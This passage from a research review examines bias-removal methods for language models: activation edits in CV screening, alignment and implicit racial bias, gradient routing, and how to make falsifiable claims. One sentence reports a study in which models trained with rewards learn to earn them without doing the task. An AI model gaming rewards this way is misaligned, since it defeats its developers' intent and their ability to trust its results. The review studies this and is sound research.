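The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. It worked even when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the overall share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

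The CVs in each comparison were otherwise identical, so this test can't detect bias already in a CV. A model may need information about the applicant's gender to correct that bias.

A model may also need to notice a group to avoid stereotyping it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with associations such as "black" with "revolver", while implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with such words itself. Alignment lowered the rate of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the rate for implicit prompts, where 50% would mean no preference, from 64.1% to 91.4%.

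Activation patching in the smaller Llama 3 8B suggested a reason. In the implicit prompts, the aligned model represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours, while the unaligned model represented race and colour about equally. Sun and colleagues think that when a model doesn't represent race, its learned safeguards against racial bias aren't triggered. They therefore fine-tuned the early layers of the aligned 8B model to represent the two words as racial terms. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, and explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. Failures to give a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%, and to about 17% when they tuned the later layers or all layers instead.

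Some of the implicit bias may be about colour rather than race. When the prompt said that the words were colours, the aligned 70B model scored 93.6%, about the same as without that hint. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. When they used names like DeShawn and Jake instead of colour words, the score was 38.5%, so the model associated the Black names with bad things less often than chance.

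That result fits the hiring study, where models also tended to favour Black candidates when race was clear. Removing race from a hiring decision may remove an overcorrection, but when a model fails to detect race in a word-matching task, an old association goes uncorrected. We don't know whether something similar happens with gender, and Sun and colleagues suggest testing it. Until someone does, it seems safest to remove gender only for tasks that don't require the model to recognise a stereotype. These may include ranking identical CVs, but not checking a job advert for sexist language.

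### Which use of gender is unwanted?

Many systems need information about gender for one purpose and not for another. A recruitment assistant may have to rank applicants without regard to gender and then refer to each one with the right pronoun.

Shan and Mueller define debiasing as removing a feature's effect on the answer where the feature is irrelevant and keeping its effect where it is relevant. But they switched off the same features in every task. If the model uses a feature for both ranking and pronouns, this also removes its effect on pronouns, where it is relevant. Switching the feature off only during ranking can meet both conditions, even if bias and knowledge share every component.

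SHIFT is already limited in this way, because it changes a classifier built on a language model, and anyone can still use the original model for other things. Karvonen and Marks apply their edit while the model is running, so a company could turn it on for ranking and off for writing letters. They say they aim to prevent biased decisions, not to erase every association with gender.

The two uses may also occur within one reply, for instance if a user asks for a ranking with a sentence about each applicant. A developer could split the request into two runs of the model and apply the edit in only one, or could cut only the path that carries gender to the ranking. Marks and colleagues score the connections between features as well as the features, so their method could suggest where to cut, although they didn't try this for gender.

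Someone also has to decide which uses of gender information are appropriate. The developer of a recruitment tool can do this in advance, but a general chatbot has to infer it from the prompt, which models did poorly in the tests of difference awareness. Cutting a path is therefore more promising for products with a narrow purpose.

### How strong should the association be?

Even if a network has a single scale of gender association, researchers can still set a target for each noun. "Sister" should almost always lead to "she". For "nurse", they can choose a reference, such as an equal split or labour statistics, and measure how close the model comes to it.

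Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 98% after "sister", 82% after "nurse" and 18% after "pilot", and that 90% of nurses and 10% of pilots are women. The model's gender associations for both jobs are 32 points too strong if the standard is an equal split, but 8 points too weak if the standard is the workforce.

The reference also determines whether one adjustment on a single scale can repair the bias without losing factual gender. Multiplying all the log-odds by 1.46 would match the workforce in this example, bringing "nurse" to 90% and "pilot" to 10%, and would raise "sister" to above 99%. Bringing both jobs to 50% would require multiplying by zero, which would also bring "sister" to 50%. Real occupations won't all fit one multiplier this neatly.

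*GRADIEND* (2025) describes a way to strengthen or weaken a model's gender associations. The method gives the model a sentence with a missing word whose gender is known from the context. It computes the weight changes that training would make for the correct word and subtracts those it would make for a word of the other gender, which cancels most changes unrelated to gender. A small network compresses the difference into a single number and learns to turn that number back into weight changes. Researchers can then choose a number to adjust the associations in either direction. Changing this number may still shift the associations for "sister" and "nurse" together, so researchers would have to check each word against its own target.

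The edit from the hiring study is unsuitable for this purpose because it moves every noun to the same point on the gender direction. It can stop a model from using gender, but it can't set different targets for "nurse" and "sister".

Testing calibration requires probabilities, not just preferred answers, which can stay the same while calibration improves.

### Can training make the two separable?

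With the methods described so far, researchers take a trained network and try to change what it does. They could instead train a network so that the unwanted part ends up in a known place.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this. In ordinary training, each example can change every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example. In the simplest version, developers set aside some parameters, let examples of the unwanted capability change only those, and delete those parameters after training.

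Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal became selective only after a short period of retraining on web text, and for the biology test also on two biology examples, after which the increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text.

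In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. At any given level of general ability, their model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because other articles also contain some biology. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of retraining on biology, compared with 13 million for a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. Their method needed 5 or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

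Shilov and colleagues also tested the model on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which overlap with biology. It did worse on these than a model trained without the biology articles, but better than one trained without articles on any of the four subjects. Tests of gender bias need the same kind of comparison, with factual knowledge about gender as the neighbouring subject.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the approach up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate removable module for each of several subjects. Removing a module gave nearly the same result as never training on the subject. In a small experiment with children's stories, a model with one topic's module removed had the same loss on that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through its training. For a model that had never seen stories on that topic,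 the figure was 65%. Much of what a model needs to predict a story is evidently general knowledge of language, which removing a module leaves in place.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to later training, where models learn from rewards and may find ways to earn them without doing the task. In their experiments, deleting the removable part greatly reduced or eliminated this behaviour. However, a wanted skill can also end up in the removable part and be deleted with it, even in a network designed to keep the two separate.

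None of these studies tried to separate gender bias from gender knowledge, which would be harder than removing virology. A virology paper can be labeled by its topic, but "The nurse said she was tired" may accurately describe a particular nurse. The stereotype comes from how often such sentences occur, so it isn't obvious which of them to label as unwanted.

Developers could route all pronouns that refer to people in gender-neutral occupations and not route pronouns that refer to words like "sister". But routing tends to draw in related material, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model, words such as "Oregon" and "Texas" became associated with that dimension too. Absorption helps when some of the unwanted examples lack a label. With labels for only half of the training data, Roland and colleagues reduced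 the removed subjects to 60% on their scale, compared with 85% when they left out the labelled documents. For gender, however, absorption could draw "sister" into the part that developers plan to delete.

The method of Shilov and colleagues may offer a safeguard. They switch off the removable part when training on examples known to be wanted, so the permanent part of the network has to learn them by itself. If these examples included many sentences about sisters and kings, the permanent part should learn factual gender. But it might also relearn the stereotype from other evidence, such as nurses called Mary.

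Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one capability may necessarily harm another that depends on the same knowledge, and claim only that routing may reduce the damage. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate two capabilities that overlap substantially. A model trained with routing would still be useful for research, because it could give researchers the known, removable stereotype they need to estimate how often their search methods succeed.

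### What does the intervention do to behaviour?

Researchers can also drop the claim about location and report what an intervention does. Such a report needs at least two numbers, one for the harm reduced and one for the ability lost:

| Intervention | Change in the harm | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with retraining, Gemma-2-2B | Worst-group accuracy rose from 18.2% to 92.9% | Overall accuracy rose from 67.7% to 95.0% |
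| Editing race and gender directions, Gemma-3 12B | Gap in interview rates fell to below 2.5 points | MMLU accuracy fell by 3.7 points |
| Fine-tuning early layers to recognise race, Llama 3 8B | Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.3% | Replies with no clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7% |

These results would mean the same whether the bias was in one component or a thousand. But none of the three studies reports whether the model could still identify a sister as female. This omission matters little for a classifier of biographies, but it would matter if someone used one of these interventions in a general chatbot. An MMLU score is a poor substitute for testing this directly, since a model could probably lose much of its ability to interpret gendered words and still answer questions about physics or law almost as well.

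A purely behavioural report also gives less reason to expect the same result elsewhere. In the hiring study, instructions not to discriminate seemed to work until Karvonen and Marks added a company description. Without an explanation of why an intervention works, researchers have to test it in many realistic settings and say which ones they tested.

### Restatement and evasion

Researchers can rescue any failed claim by weakening it until no result could count against it. An honest restatement should meet four conditions.

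The researchers should define the new construct before they run the experiment. If they planned to measure bias against an equal split between "he" and "she" but switched to labour statistics after seeing the scores, a large measured bias after "nurse" could nearly disappear without any change to the model. A construct revised after a failed experiment needs to be tested on new data, as Cronbach and Meehl argued.

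Researchers should also list in advance the abilities the model has to keep. If they write the list afterwards, they may be tempted to include only the abilities that survived.

The new claim has to make a prediction that could turn out false. The claim that "this circuit is involved in processing gender" is hard to prove false, since many parts of a network are involved to some degree. The claim that sycophancy divides into agreement and praise was easier to test, because steering one might well have changed the other.

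Finally, the new claim should still address the harm that prompted the research. Calling a "gender bias circuit" a "gender circuit" may be more accurate, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the model rejects because of gender. The new claim is fine as a finding about the network, as long as nobody presents it as progress in reducing the bias.

### One claim, before and after

Here is a typical claim of the old kind: "Gender bias in this model is located in these 50 neurons, and removing them debiases the model." Someone who wants to use the model to screen CVs could replace it with this:

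"When this model screens CVs, moving its activations to the midpoint of the gender direction keeps the gap in interview rates between matched CVs from women and men below 1 percentage point. This holds for employers and job adverts that we did not use to develop the edit. Accuracy on general knowledge falls by at most 1 point, and accuracy at identifying who a pronoun refers to in a CV or reference falls by at most 2."

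| | Old claim | New claim |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | "Gender bias", with no definition | Gap in interview rates between matched CVs |
| Abilities to keep | None listed | General knowledge, and understanding pronouns in applications |
| Result that would refute it | Unclear, because any lower bias score seems to support it | A gap of 1 point or more, or a larger loss of either ability |
| Harm addressed | Not specified | Unequal treatment of applicants |

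The new claim could be true even if the model uses the same components for "nurse" and "sister", because it doesn't mention neurons. It could also easily be false. Of the four models that Karvonen and Marks edited, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B lost less than 1 point on MMLU, but both Gemma-3 models lost more. These results were already available when the 1-point limit was chosen, so testing the claim requires a new model or new data.

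It also needs enough CVs. If the model decides differently on 5% of matched pairs, estimating the gap to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1,900 independent pairs. Showing that the gap is below 1 point takes more, unless the estimate is very close to zero.

The prediction about pronouns is the riskiest. In a reference that reads "Mr Lee managed Ms Cole and says he would hire her again", the gender of the pronouns shows who would hire whom. The edit acts on every word and every layer, so it may make such sentences harder to understand. If it does, the researchers should report that the claim failed. They could then try a narrower edit, only on the final decision, but that would be a new claim needing its own test.

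Even if the new claim passes its test, it covers only hiring. The same model might still make every nurse in its stories a woman, which is a different harm. For stories, it is better to ask how strong the association between nurses and women should be. The test would compare the model's stories with a reference chosen in advance and check that the model still refers to sisters as "she".
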